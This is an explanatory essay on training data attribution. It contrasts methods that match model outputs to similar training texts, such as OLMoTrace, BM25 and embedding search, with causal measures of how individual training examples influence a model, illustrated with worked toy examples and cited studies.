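# Matching and causal influence in tracing model outputs to training data

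## Two questions about where an output came from

Training data attribution links a machine-learning model's output to particular items in its training data. Engineers use it to find mislabelled or harmful data, and some writers and publishers now want it as a basis for credit and payment. The term covers two kinds of methods. Matching ranks training items by how closely they resemble the output, either in wording or in a numerical representation of the text. Causal methods estimate how the model would have behaved if the training data had been different. Both produce a ranked list of training texts, and the two lists can look much the same on a screen.

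OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, produced the phrase "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that found those exact words in the training data and displayed ten documents containing them. Ten is the most it displays for any phrase, so there may be more. A user can open a document, look up the web page it came from and check the fact. The match alone doesn't show that the model got the fact from any of these documents.

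That conclusion conflates two claims. The first is that a training document contains this sentence, which the search settles. The second is that the model would not have produced the sentence without that document, which is a claim about a model trained on different data. OLMo's training data held 3.2 billion documents, and many of them probably mention the Space Needle and the World's Fair in other words, so deleting the ten pages might well leave the answer unchanged. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output, but they also describe shared wording as a heuristic for finding influential examples. These positions are compatible because a match can make influence more likely without establishing it.

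### What training does to a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training sets the parameters. A training example is one item in the data, such as a web page or a question with a good answer. The loss on an example is a number that measures how badly the model predicts it. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave the actual text a low probability. If θ stands for all the parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on example z, then training on n examples looks for values of θ that make the average loss small:

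L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(z₁; θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ; θ)]

Training adjusts the model's parameters using the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. Each training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a few examples. Over the course of training, billions of documents contribute to changes in the same parameters. The finished model holds no record of which document caused which change, so nobody can look up the answer to the causal question.

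Training also happens in stages, any of which may influence an output. Pretraining uses a huge and varied body of text, and fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set chosen for some purpose, such as answering questions politely. For the largest OLMo model that the search tool covers, pretraining used about 4,575 billion tokens, a middle stage 34 billion, and the later stages 1.6 billion.

As a model processes a text, it turns the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Texts that the model handles in similar ways tend to get similar vectors, so comparing vectors can reveal a resemblance between two passages that share hardly any words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training texts in this way, using the model's own vectors. This brings the comparison closer to the model's workings, but it still measures resemblance. The paper expressly disclaims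 any finding of influence, which "would require approximating counterfactuals over retraining".

### Each claim can hold without the other

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that an output can match a passage in the training data without depending on that passage. They trained models of several sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gathered the 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word after seeing the first 25 tokens. The model with 1.6 billion parameters could finish 151,598 passages this way, and a search of the training data would have returned an exact match for every one. The researchers deleted all the exact copies and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

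The model could still produce those passages mostly because its training data contained other text very like them. The researchers searched the original data for close matches to a small random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates every time. When they removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the model still produced about 1% of the passages, and a growing share of these were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. So producing a passage usually required similar text in the training data, but not an exact copy. Still, at least 60% of the passages stopped coming out word for word once the exact copies were removed. Some of that loss may be chance variation between two training runs, but it suggests that an output often does depend on the text it exactly matches.

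An output can depend on training data without matching any document, as when a model learns something that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only distances and compass directions between known cities and places with meaningless labels, such as "City 50337". A typical document put City 50337 16,900 km from Sydney. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the labelled place, so that no nearby city would reveal its identity. The fine-tuned model could identify City 50337 as Paris, place it in France, and say what people eat there.

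No training document contains that answer. Yet the answer depends on the fine-tuning data, because the label was a random number and nothing else tied it to Paris. It also depends on pretraining, which supplied the knowledge of geography and food. A matching method that searched for the label would return thousands of distance documents, none of which contains the model's answer. Across ten fine-tuned models, the researchers found correct answers consistently more often than their baseline, which measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked about the other unknown places. The inference often failed on harder tasks and with smaller models.

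In the Paris case, the output also depends on a group of training examples, which the phrase "without this page" obscures. There were about 5,000 examples for each unknown place, and removing any single one would presumably change nothing.

### Names for the two questions

Researchers have used the word "attribution" for both kinds of link, often without saying which they meant. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, proposed separate names. An attribution is corroborative if the source supports the output, which it can do by containing the same words, containing a paraphrase, or logically implying the output. The source can be any document, whether or not the model trained on it. It doesn't matter which model produced the output, because the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model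 equally well.

A contributive attribution scores a source in a model's training data by comparing the model with a counterfactual one trained on the same data minus that source. The comparison can use the loss, which shows how much less probable the original answer becomes, or the answer itself. Suppose a model, asked for the diameter of the moon, replies "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source led the new model to reply "At least 3,000 kilometers", the answer would have lost information, and the source would count as contributive. If the new reply were "3,475,000 meters", the wording would have changed but the claim would not, so the source would count as contributive on a test of exact wording but not on a test of meaning. Even for a fixed deletion, then, whether a source contributed depends on what counts as a change. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026)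 makes the more general point that influence has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the data and the training that follows.

The corroborative category is a little broad because it covers both texts that share words with an output and texts that support its content. A page could contain the exact Space Needle phrase in a list of common errors, where it would match the output without supporting it. It is safer to use "matching" for resemblance and "factual support" for a text that states or entails what the model said.

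In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) set out three criteria for attribution that interested groups, including authors, publishers, AI companies and users, could agree to use. The first is similarity between the output and an existing text. They think this is the easiest for people to understand, but stress that it does not show that the model relied on the text. Similarity is also broader than corroboration, since two stories can share a plot or a style without either confirming anything in the other. The second criterion is causal influence, which can be hard to recognize because a text that influenced the output may look unrelated to it. The third is whether anyone used the data at all in developing or running the model, which is a matter of record and does not have to be estimated. This criterion would suit,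 for instance, a dataset whose licence requires only acknowledgment.

The choice between these questions affects how authors are paid. A scheme based on similarity would pay an author for a page that the model could have done without, and might pay nothing to authors whose texts shaped the answer but do not resemble it. A flat fee for use would pay them all the same amount.

Researchers sometimes ask which training examples caused an output, then grade the answers by whether the examples match it. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a method for estimating influence, defines "fact tracing" as identifying the training examples that cause a language model to generate a given fact. Its benchmark, however, scores methods on whether they retrieve training texts that express the same fact, so a method that correctly found an influential text on another subject would score lower. *A Survey of Data Attribution*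 (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the whole field as the measurement of influence but also lists similarity methods among its techniques.

### Two lineages

The two questions come from separate traditions. Matching descends from text search. Its tools include indexes that locate an exact phrase in trillions of tokens, and ranking formulas such as BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Causal methods descend from the statistics of the 1970s. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is in essence the derivative of a statistical estimate with respect to the data behind it. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked how far a fitted line or surface moves when one deletes a single data point and fits again. For ordinary linear regression Cook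 showed that there is no need to refit. The distance moved is

Dᵢ = (tᵢ² / p) × (variance of the i-th prediction / variance of the i-th residual)

where a residual is the gap between a data point and its prediction, tᵢ is the i-th residual divided by its standard error, and p is the number of fitted coefficients. The first factor measures how badly the point fits, and the second how much pull its position gives it. Cook applied this to a well-known set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year that fitted worst was 1956, with a D of 0.23. The year whose removal would have moved the estimates most was 1951, at 0.61, and neither factor taken alone would have singled it out. The most conspicuous data point was not the most influential one, even in a table of sixteen rows.

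Neural networks offer no such exact shortcut. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the older mathematics into an approximation that uses gradients, and most current research on influence builds on it. They also compared influence with resemblance, using a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Some training images of a 7 made the classifier less confident that a test image was a 7. Pixel similarity did not reveal this, because by that measure every training 7 counted as helpful.

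### The other "causal tracing"

The term "causal tracing" usually refers to a different technique, which locates where a trained network stores a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave it that name in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They also happen to use the Space Needle as their example, and run the model three times on a prompt that asks which city the tower is in. The first run is normal, and they save the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. In the second, they add noise to the name "Space Needle", and the model tends to stop answering correctly. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved activation, to test whether the model again predicts "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle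 layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

These experiments are causal, but they alter the model's computation and leave the training data unchanged. They can indicate which layer carries the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, but not which documents put it there. The term is still used in this sense, for example in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) avoid the confusion by calling the search inside the network "model structure sourcing" and the search through the data "training data sourcing".

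## What matching methods measure

Matching methods compare training texts with a query, meaning the prompt and output whose origin someone wants to know. They mostly use four kinds of resemblance: identical wording, shared words, similar vectors from a separate embedding model, and similar vectors from the model under study. The reason two texts matched is harder to see when a method uses vectors.

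### Identical wording

The simplest match is a run of tokens that appears in both the output and the training data. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the data in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this with a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the text that follows it.

Their toy example is the string "aabaca". Its six suffixes, in alphabetical order, are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The array stores only their starting positions, which are 5, 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4, counting from zero. Suffixes that begin with the same string are next to each other in this order. The four that begin with "a" take up the first four places, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. It does this by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, and a list of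 half a trillion entries needs only about 40 halvings. The index takes 7 bytes per token, and one machine with 128 processors built it for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days. Counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was.

Short matches mean very little in an index this large. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with an index of 360 billion tokens, after removing any indexed document that overlapped heavily with the test set. At each point in a test document, they measured how many of the immediately preceding tokens also appeared as an unbroken run somewhere in the index. The median was six tokens, and much of this is presumably common phrasing. Match length also depends on the method of choosing tokens. When the language model Llama 2 always chose the most probable next token, its text matched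 the index for longer stretches than human text did. Adding randomness shortened the matches, even though the model and the index stayed the same. Match length is therefore at best a rough guide to how much the matching text influenced an output.

### Shared words

BM25 drops the requirement that words appear in the same order. It adds up a score for each query word that a document contains:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length of D / average length))

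Here f is the number of times the word q appears in document D, and k and b are constants, often set to 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In one common version it is ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Because f appears in both the numerator and the denominator, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The length term stops long documents from scoring well just because they contain more words.

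Suppose the query is "space needle built" and the collection has 1,000 documents averaging 10 words. Document A, "The Space Needle opened in Seattle in 1962", has 8 words. Document B, "NASA built a space station, then built another space station in space", has 12.

| Query word | Documents containing it | IDF | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 100 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| needle | 5 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
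| built | 200 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Total | | | 8.2 | 5.6 |

For "needle" in document A, the calculation is 5.2 × 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × 0.85), or about 5.7. Document A scores higher than document B because "needle" is rare, even though A contains only two occurrences of query words and B contains five. A third document, "Seattle's famous tower went up for a world's fair", would score zero. BM25 finds texts that use the same vocabulary, which usually means texts on the same subject, but it misses paraphrases that avoid the query's words.

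### How OLMoTrace combines them

OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute's search tool, uses exact matching to find documents in OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, and BM25 to rank them. For each position in a response, it finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues found that this takes a single lookup, rather than separate searches for one token, then two, then three. The tool searches for the whole string from that position to the end of the response. The data rarely contains the whole string, but the search still ends where it would go in a sorted list of the data's suffixes, and one of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it. For example, if "abc" would go between "abaca" and "aca", it shares two letters with the first and one with the second, so the longest match is "ab".

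OLMoTrace discards any run that lies inside a longer one. A run also can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end partway through a word. Many runs usually remain, so the program keeps the least probable ones, one for every 20 tokens of the response, rounding up. It estimates a run's probability by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A phrase of three tokens that each make up one in 10,000 of the corpus gets a probability of 1 in a trillion. A phrase of six tokens that each make up one in 50 gets about 1 in 16 billion, so the shorter phrase ranks higher. An earlier version kept the longest runs instead, and the documents it found were less relevant.

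For each run it keeps, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping runs, as well as passages from the same document. It then ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's response together as the query. The collection for BM25 is only the set of documents that the exact search has already found, so BM25 can reorder them but can't add one that expresses the same idea in different words.

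In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, finding the runs and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also checked whether the documents were on topic. A human expert first scored them from 0 to 3, and the team then switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose scores correlated fairly well with the expert's (0.73). In the final version, GPT-4o gave a score of 2 or 3, which counted as relevant, to 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five. Almost half of the documents that a user sees first may therefore be off topic or too general. The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace* describes a query about Microsoft's 50th anniversary that returned a document about the Soviet Union.

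Exact matching also fails when someone changes a few words in a long passage. This is common in code, where a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with a method called HST on code with renamed variables. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely include a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than HST. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many other programs shared.

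### Similar vectors

An embedding model is a separate neural network that sums up the meaning of a passage in a single vector. The usual way to compare the vectors is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

similarity(y, d) = φ(y) · φ(d) / (‖φ(y)‖ × ‖φ(d)‖)

Here φ(y) is the vector for the output, φ(d) is the vector for a training text, and ‖ ‖ means length. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

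In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used semantic similarity to compare the outputs of SmolLM, a family of small language models, with its public training data. They cut the entire pretraining corpus into pieces of 512 tokens and converted these to vectors. The vectors and their indexes took up about 20 terabytes. For each output, they retrieved the 100 nearest pieces, then used a slower model to compare those pieces with the output more closely. This method can find paraphrases that share no long run of words with the output.

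Raw similarity scores are hard to interpret. Retrieval systems tend to favour short documents and documents that give the relevant information early. A similarity of 0.8 might also be remarkable for one kind of text and ordinary for another. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each score by the median score for human writing of the same length and, where possible, the same kind, none of it from the training data. When SmolLM models continued a 1,000-token passage, the result was about 1, so their text was no closer to the training data than human text. With no passage to continue, the models produced text that was closer to the data. Similarity scores can't show that the models were "drawing on" their pretraining data, as the paper describes it. A model with no prompt may simply write about subjects that its training data covers heavily, and text on those subjects would have close neighbours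 whoever wrote it.

An outside embedding model may also place texts close together that the model under study does not. Representation similarity avoids this problem by using the studied model's own vectors. One of the comparison methods in *STRIDE* (2026) averages the model's final-layer vectors over all the tokens in a text to get one vector per text. Other layers and other ways of averaging would give different rankings. Texts can also have similar vectors for reasons other than meaning. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports a case in which the nearest training examples had similar formatting to the test example but no obvious connection in meaning. That may correctly describe how the model groups texts, but it would puzzle someone who expected a list of sources.

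At full scale, a matching method may have to compare the studied model's vectors with vectors from a different model. The retrieval system in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* covers about 11 billion passages, whose vectors come from a different model. To search them, the system averages the studied model's vectors for a passage of output, then uses a small trained network to translate the average into the other model's vector space. Even with each stored vector compressed from 4,096 bytes to 64, the index takes up 808 gigabytes. The compression seems to do little harm, since when the researchers searched for 1,000 passages that were already in the index, the right one came up in the top ten 96.8% of the time. The translation matters more for what a match means, because the studied model never processes the stored passages during the search. A close match is therefore only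 indirect evidence that the studied model represents the two texts alike.

### What the builders claim

The people who build these systems mostly don't claim to have found causes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes a disclaimer headed "Similarity not causation", though elsewhere it calls its retrieval a scalable proxy for influence. At the launch of OLMoTrace, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a senior director at the Allen Institute, said, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense," according to the news site GeekWire. Jiacheng Liu, the tool's lead researcher, told The AI Economy that it showed "associations, connections". But in the same article, the institute's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, made the much stronger claim that it showed "what is the source of that model's response".

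Claims can also become more definite as others repeat them. When OLMo solved a 2024 mathematics competition problem, OLMoTrace found one step of its working word for word in the post-training data. The step calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. HKUST Library's guide to the tool, *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, says the model could easily have memorized the expression. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* says the tool "showed" that the solution had been memorized. But because there is only one right answer and the notation is standard, a model that had learned to do the calculation would write much the same thing as one that had memorized it.

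The same objection applies to an example in which the institute's researchers found the sum 36 + 59, with its answer, several times in their training data. GeekWire took this to mean that a model might well be repeating the answer instead of working it out. Giving the model sums that aren't in the data would be a better test.

### From a match to a cause

If the index is accurate, an exact match shows that the text was in the corpus. A high BM25 or embedding score is evidence that a training text is relevant to the output, but someone still has to read the text to be sure. Close internal vectors show that the model represents two texts similarly, at the layer and with the averaging that the researcher chose.

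To conclude that the output depended on the text, one also has to assume that training on the text made the output more likely. It may not have, because the model may already have learned the same thing elsewhere. One also has to rule out other explanations for the resemblance, such as the model copying the words from the user's prompt, or the output and the document agreeing because both are correct. If the claim is about one particular document, it also requires that the rest of the data was not enough to produce the output. In the Space Needle example, the rest of the data may well have been enough.

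These assumptions are more plausible in some cases than in others. OLMo 2 13B, one of the institute's models, falsely stated that its knowledge ended in August 2023. According to HKUST Library, the institute used OLMoTrace to trace the claim to post-training data, then improved the larger 32B model. The Decoder also reports that the wrong date came from fine-tuning examples. The match is fairly good evidence of a cause here because the date was wrong, so the model and the examples didn't agree merely because both were right. Post-training data is also a tiny share of the total, and it shapes how the model answers questions about itself.

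Still, the model could have learned the date from the many web pages that discuss other chatbots and their cutoff dates. Correcting the data for a larger model wouldn't show where the 13B model learned it, because the two models also differ in size. The clearest test would be to retrain the 13B model without those examples and ask it again.

A match is also a poor guide to whether an output is true. HKUST Library suggests that passages with no exact match may be hallucinations, or false statements made up by the model, but a correct answer in new wording would also have no match. A false answer might have several matches. Liu told reporters, according to GeekWire, that some training documents contain errors that mislead the model.

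### The case for matching

Supporters of matching argue that it gives people something they can check. Liu contrasted OLMoTrace with models' confidence scores for their own answers, which he said were usually inflated. In VentureBeat's *What's inside the LLM*, he said that users can see for themselves where the output and the training documents match. They can open a document and judge its relevance without knowing anything about neural networks. An influence score is much harder to check because it is a prediction about a model that usually nobody has trained.

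Matching can also cover the entire training set. Liu, Blanton and colleagues' search does this in seconds, while they consider influence functions to require too much computation to run over trillions of tokens. A method that can examine only a sample of the data may miss the document that matters, however good its estimates are. Companies that keep their training data private could run the same kind of search internally. The Allen Institute has already found it useful for cleaning data. Liu told VentureBeat that it had shown that some of OLMo 2's post-training data "was not good". An engineer who finds false statements in the data has reason to remove them whether or not they caused a particular error.

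For some purposes, people only need to know whether a match exists. OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits. This match shows that the phrase wasn't new, even if the model would have written it without training on the fan fiction.

Matching could also serve as a first step, cutting billions of documents down to a few hundred for a slower causal method to examine. This would work only if the most influential documents tend to be among the most similar ones. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) investigates this by comparing the ranking of documents by influence with their ranking by similarity.

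## What it means for a training example to influence an output

Comparing a ranking by influence with a ranking by similarity requires an exact definition of influence. Li and colleagues build one from three choices, which together make up a specification. The behaviour, B, is a number that describes what a model does with the query, such as the loss on its answer. The intervention, P, is a change to one training example, such as deleting it. The training process, T, is the procedure that turns this change into a new model. The influence of example k on query q is then

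I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)]

where θ is the actual model, θₖ is the model that the intervention on example k would have produced, and E is an average over any randomness in training. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so the same effect can have a plus sign in one paper and a minus sign in another.

The best-known definition is leave-one-out influence, which is how much the model's behaviour changes when it is retrained without one example. This is close to what people ordinarily mean when they say something made a difference. Other definitions suit other purposes, and they can rank the same examples differently.

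### Three points and a line

A model with one parameter is small enough to retrain by hand. It predicts y = wx, and its training data are three points: A (2, 2), B (10, 20) and C (1, 1). Least squares chooses the w that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For a line through the origin, that w is the sum of x times y divided by the sum of x squared:

w = (2×2 + 10×20 + 1×1) / (2² + 10² + 1²) = 205/105 ≈ 1.952

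For the query x = 2, the model predicts 3.905. In this example, the behaviour is this prediction, the intervention is removal, and the training process is a complete refit. Removing a point takes its terms out of both sums.

| Point removed | New w | New prediction at x = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | 201/101 ≈ 1.990 | 3.980 | +0.075 |
| B (10, 20) | 5/5 = 1 | 2.000 | −1.905 |
| C (1, 1) | 204/104 ≈ 1.962 | 3.923 | +0.018 |

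A has the same input as the query, so a method that ranked the points by distance would put A first and B last. But removing A hardly changes the prediction, and the change is upwards because A had been pulling the line down towards its own value of 2. Removing B, the most distant point, changes the prediction 25 times as much. B supplies 100 of the 105 in the denominator, so it almost entirely determines the line. Without B, the line drops to y = x, which passes through both A and C.

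The example is extreme because the model has only one parameter, so a distant point necessarily affects the query. A more flexible model could fit B without changing its prediction at x = 2 so much. But a neural network's training examples also affect the same parameters, so a text can influence an answer on a subject it never mentions.

### Removing, reweighting and rewriting

We can also keep an example in the data but change its weight or contents. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) lists removal, reweighting and modification as ways to measure how much an example shaped a model. In the three-point example, these methods produce different results.

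Suppose one of the points counts twice. Doubling A lowers the prediction by 0.070, doubling B raises it by 0.046, and doubling C lowers it by 0.018. A is now the most influential point, although B was far ahead under removal. The original line already passes within 0.5 of B, so giving B more weight can't pull it much closer, whereas removing B lets the line fall a long way. Both rankings are correct, but an engineer considering deleting a document needs the effect of removal, while one considering adding more copies needs the effect of extra weight.

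Rewriting an example also requires choosing a replacement. Changing B from (10, 20) to (10, 10) puts it on the line y = x and lowers the prediction by 1.905, the same amount as removing it. Changing it to (10, 30) raises the prediction by 1.905. If a web page contains a false date, people may want to know what the model would have output had the page contained the right one. Deleting the page wouldn't show this, because a model trained without it might not have learned the date at all.

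### What to measure

The prediction itself is one possible behaviour, and the loss is another. Removing B changes the prediction at x = 2 by the same amount whatever the right answer is, but whether the loss rises or falls depends on the right answer. If the right answer is 4, removing B raises the squared error from 0.009 to 4, so B was helpful. If the right answer is 2, removing B cuts the squared error from 3.63 to zero, so B was harmful.

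With language models, the behaviour a method measures can determine which training examples it finds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with worked answers, after giving 500 of them a wrong final answer and another 500 an irrelevant explanation. Methods were fairly good or very good at finding the wrong answers when they measured the model's score for the answer, but little better than chance when they measured the loss on the explanation. The loss on the explanation worked better for finding the irrelevant explanations. A single loss averaged over the whole response can hide a wrong answer, since the answer may be only one token out of dozens.

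*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) uses uncertainty as the behaviour, scoring a set of examples by how much less certain the model would be about the query without them. For the three-point line, the standard formula makes the variance of the prediction proportional to x² divided by the sum of the squared training inputs, so removing B multiplies the variance by 21. The y values don't appear in the formula, so changing B to (10, 10) would nearly halve the prediction without changing the uncertainty. The score therefore identifies the examples that made the model more certain of its answer, but not whether they raised or lowered the prediction.

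### Retraining or taking one more step

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so many methods instead estimate how the output would change if the finished model took one more training step on an example. For the three-point line, with a step size of 0.001, a step on A lowers the prediction by 0.015, a step on B raises it by 0.019, and a step on C lowers it by 0.004. B still has the largest effect, but it is only about a quarter larger than A's.

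Taking one more training step on an example measures what it could still teach the finished model, while retraining without the example measures what the model would have lacked without it. These effects can be very different. If the model has learned an example perfectly, the gradient of its loss is zero, so another step on it would change nothing, even if the model could never have produced the answer without it. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) compared the two effects on small image classifiers. Several gradient-based scores agreed considerably with the effect of one more step, but on average none of them correlated with the effect of retraining without the example.

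*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between retraining from random parameters and continuing to train the finished model, in both cases without the example. For the three-point line, both methods give the same result because there is only one best w. A neural network usually has many settings that fit the data about equally well, and the one it ends up with depends on where training starts. Engineers also tend to stop training before the network has fitted the data as closely as it could. If they then continue without one example, the network keeps learning from all the others, so much of the change may come from the extra training rather than the missing example.

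Bae and colleagues used these distinctions to defend influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of reweighting an example. Earlier researchers had called influence functions unreliable because they often failed to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues found that most of the mismatch arose because influence functions and retraining answer different questions, and much less of it came from calculation errors. In their view, influence functions accurately estimate what would happen if the network adjusted to the loss of an example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. That is useful for finding mislabelled data. But an author who wants to know what a model would be like if it had never trained on her book is asking about retraining from scratch, so this estimate may not help her.

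An example's influence can also depend on when the model sees it during training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) uses a version of leave-one-out influence that removes an example from one step of one training run. Two identical examples can then have different influence because the model saw them at different stages. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) dropped the example "dog" from a toy model's training for a limited period, starting at various points. The period that mattered most was different for the effect on "cat" than for the effect on "sparrow".

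Later training data sometimes depend on the model too. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score and trains on the result, so changing an early example can change what it tries next. Rege describes a learner that acts twice and updates itself after each action. One could measure the first round's influence by weakening the first update, then either keeping the second round as it happened or letting the altered learner act again. Rege gives an example in which these two methods yield effects with opposite signs. Letting the learner act again captures the whole effect, but Rege proves that replaying the original records can't generally reveal it. Rege says this problem arises in the later training of language models.

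### Changing one choice at a time

Rankings might also differ because methods make errors, so Li and colleagues studied a case where they could calculate the effects almost exactly. They trained a simple classifier, with a single best setting of its parameters, on 20,000 small clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training images by influence, then changed the behaviour, the intervention or the training process while keeping the other two fixed. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

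| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap in top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and lead over the strongest rival class | 0.75 | 93% |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw score for one class | 0.41 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and very small extra weight | 0.98 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and very large extra weight | 0.77 | 59% |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.96 | 91% |
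| Training process | One step and full readjustment | 0.04 | 38% |

The training process made the biggest difference. The images' ranking after one step barely predicted how they would rank if the model fully readjusted to a slight change in their weight, although the two rankings shared far more of their top 5% than they would by chance. The figures for full readjustment are a little less exact than the others because Li and colleagues used a formula with a stabilizing term. But that term tends to make the result more like that of a single step, so it probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

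The choice of intervention mattered less here than in the three-point example. Removing images gave nearly the same ranking as slightly reweighting them, presumably because no single image among 20,000 could affect the model as much as B affects the line. If the classifier's training loss was an average over all the images, as is usual, the smallest extra weight was equivalent to adding a fifth of a copy of an image, and the largest to adding about 2,000 copies.

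When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the rankings for removal and for extra weight were unrelated. They had reversed the sign of the removal scores so that they would match the extra-weight scores, but the signs then matched for only about 5% to 11% of images. One would expect this if the network hadn't finished learning and both scores mostly reflected the additional training, as Bae and colleagues' argument suggests.

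### Similarity recast as influence

The definition is broad enough to include a form of matching. Li and colleagues show that the dot product of two texts' vectors, a common similarity score, is the exact influence under a specially constructed specification. In this specification, the part of the model that produces the vectors is frozen, and a linear layer turns each vector into an output. One training step then raises the output for the training example, whatever its label. The output for the query rises by the step size times the dot product of the two vectors.

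This doesn't show that similarity measures what the training data did, because nobody trains a model by raising its output on every example regardless of the label. In the three-point example, if each point's vector is just its x value, every dot product with the query is positive, which would mean that all three points raise the prediction. But A and C lower it, because their y values lie below the line. A score that equals the influence under some specification is therefore useful only if that specification describes a change somebody wants to know about.

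### When chance outweighs the example

The definition uses an average because training is partly random. Engineers usually start a network from random parameters and show it the data in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. If a researcher deletes an example, retrains with a new seed and gets a different answer, the change may be due to the new seed rather than the deletion.

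Nguyen and colleagues measured how serious this problem is. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training image, running each version ten times and saving five models from the end of each run. They then tested whether the difference in loss on each test image stood out from the random variation. With 150 training images of handwritten digits and random starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.331, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, it was 0.692. When every run on the digits started from the same parameters and only the order of the data varied, the average fell to 0.025, so most of the noise there came from the starting parameters. These figures are rough. A well-calibrated test would average about 0.5 if removing an image never had any effect, so 0.692 suggests that the test overstated the noise.

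They concluded that attribution is trustworthy only for the rare pairs of training and test examples whose connection stands out from the noise. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful, concluding in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out influence is "not broken, just noisy". On this view, each example has a definite effect on the range of models that training could produce, but researchers need many training runs to detect it.

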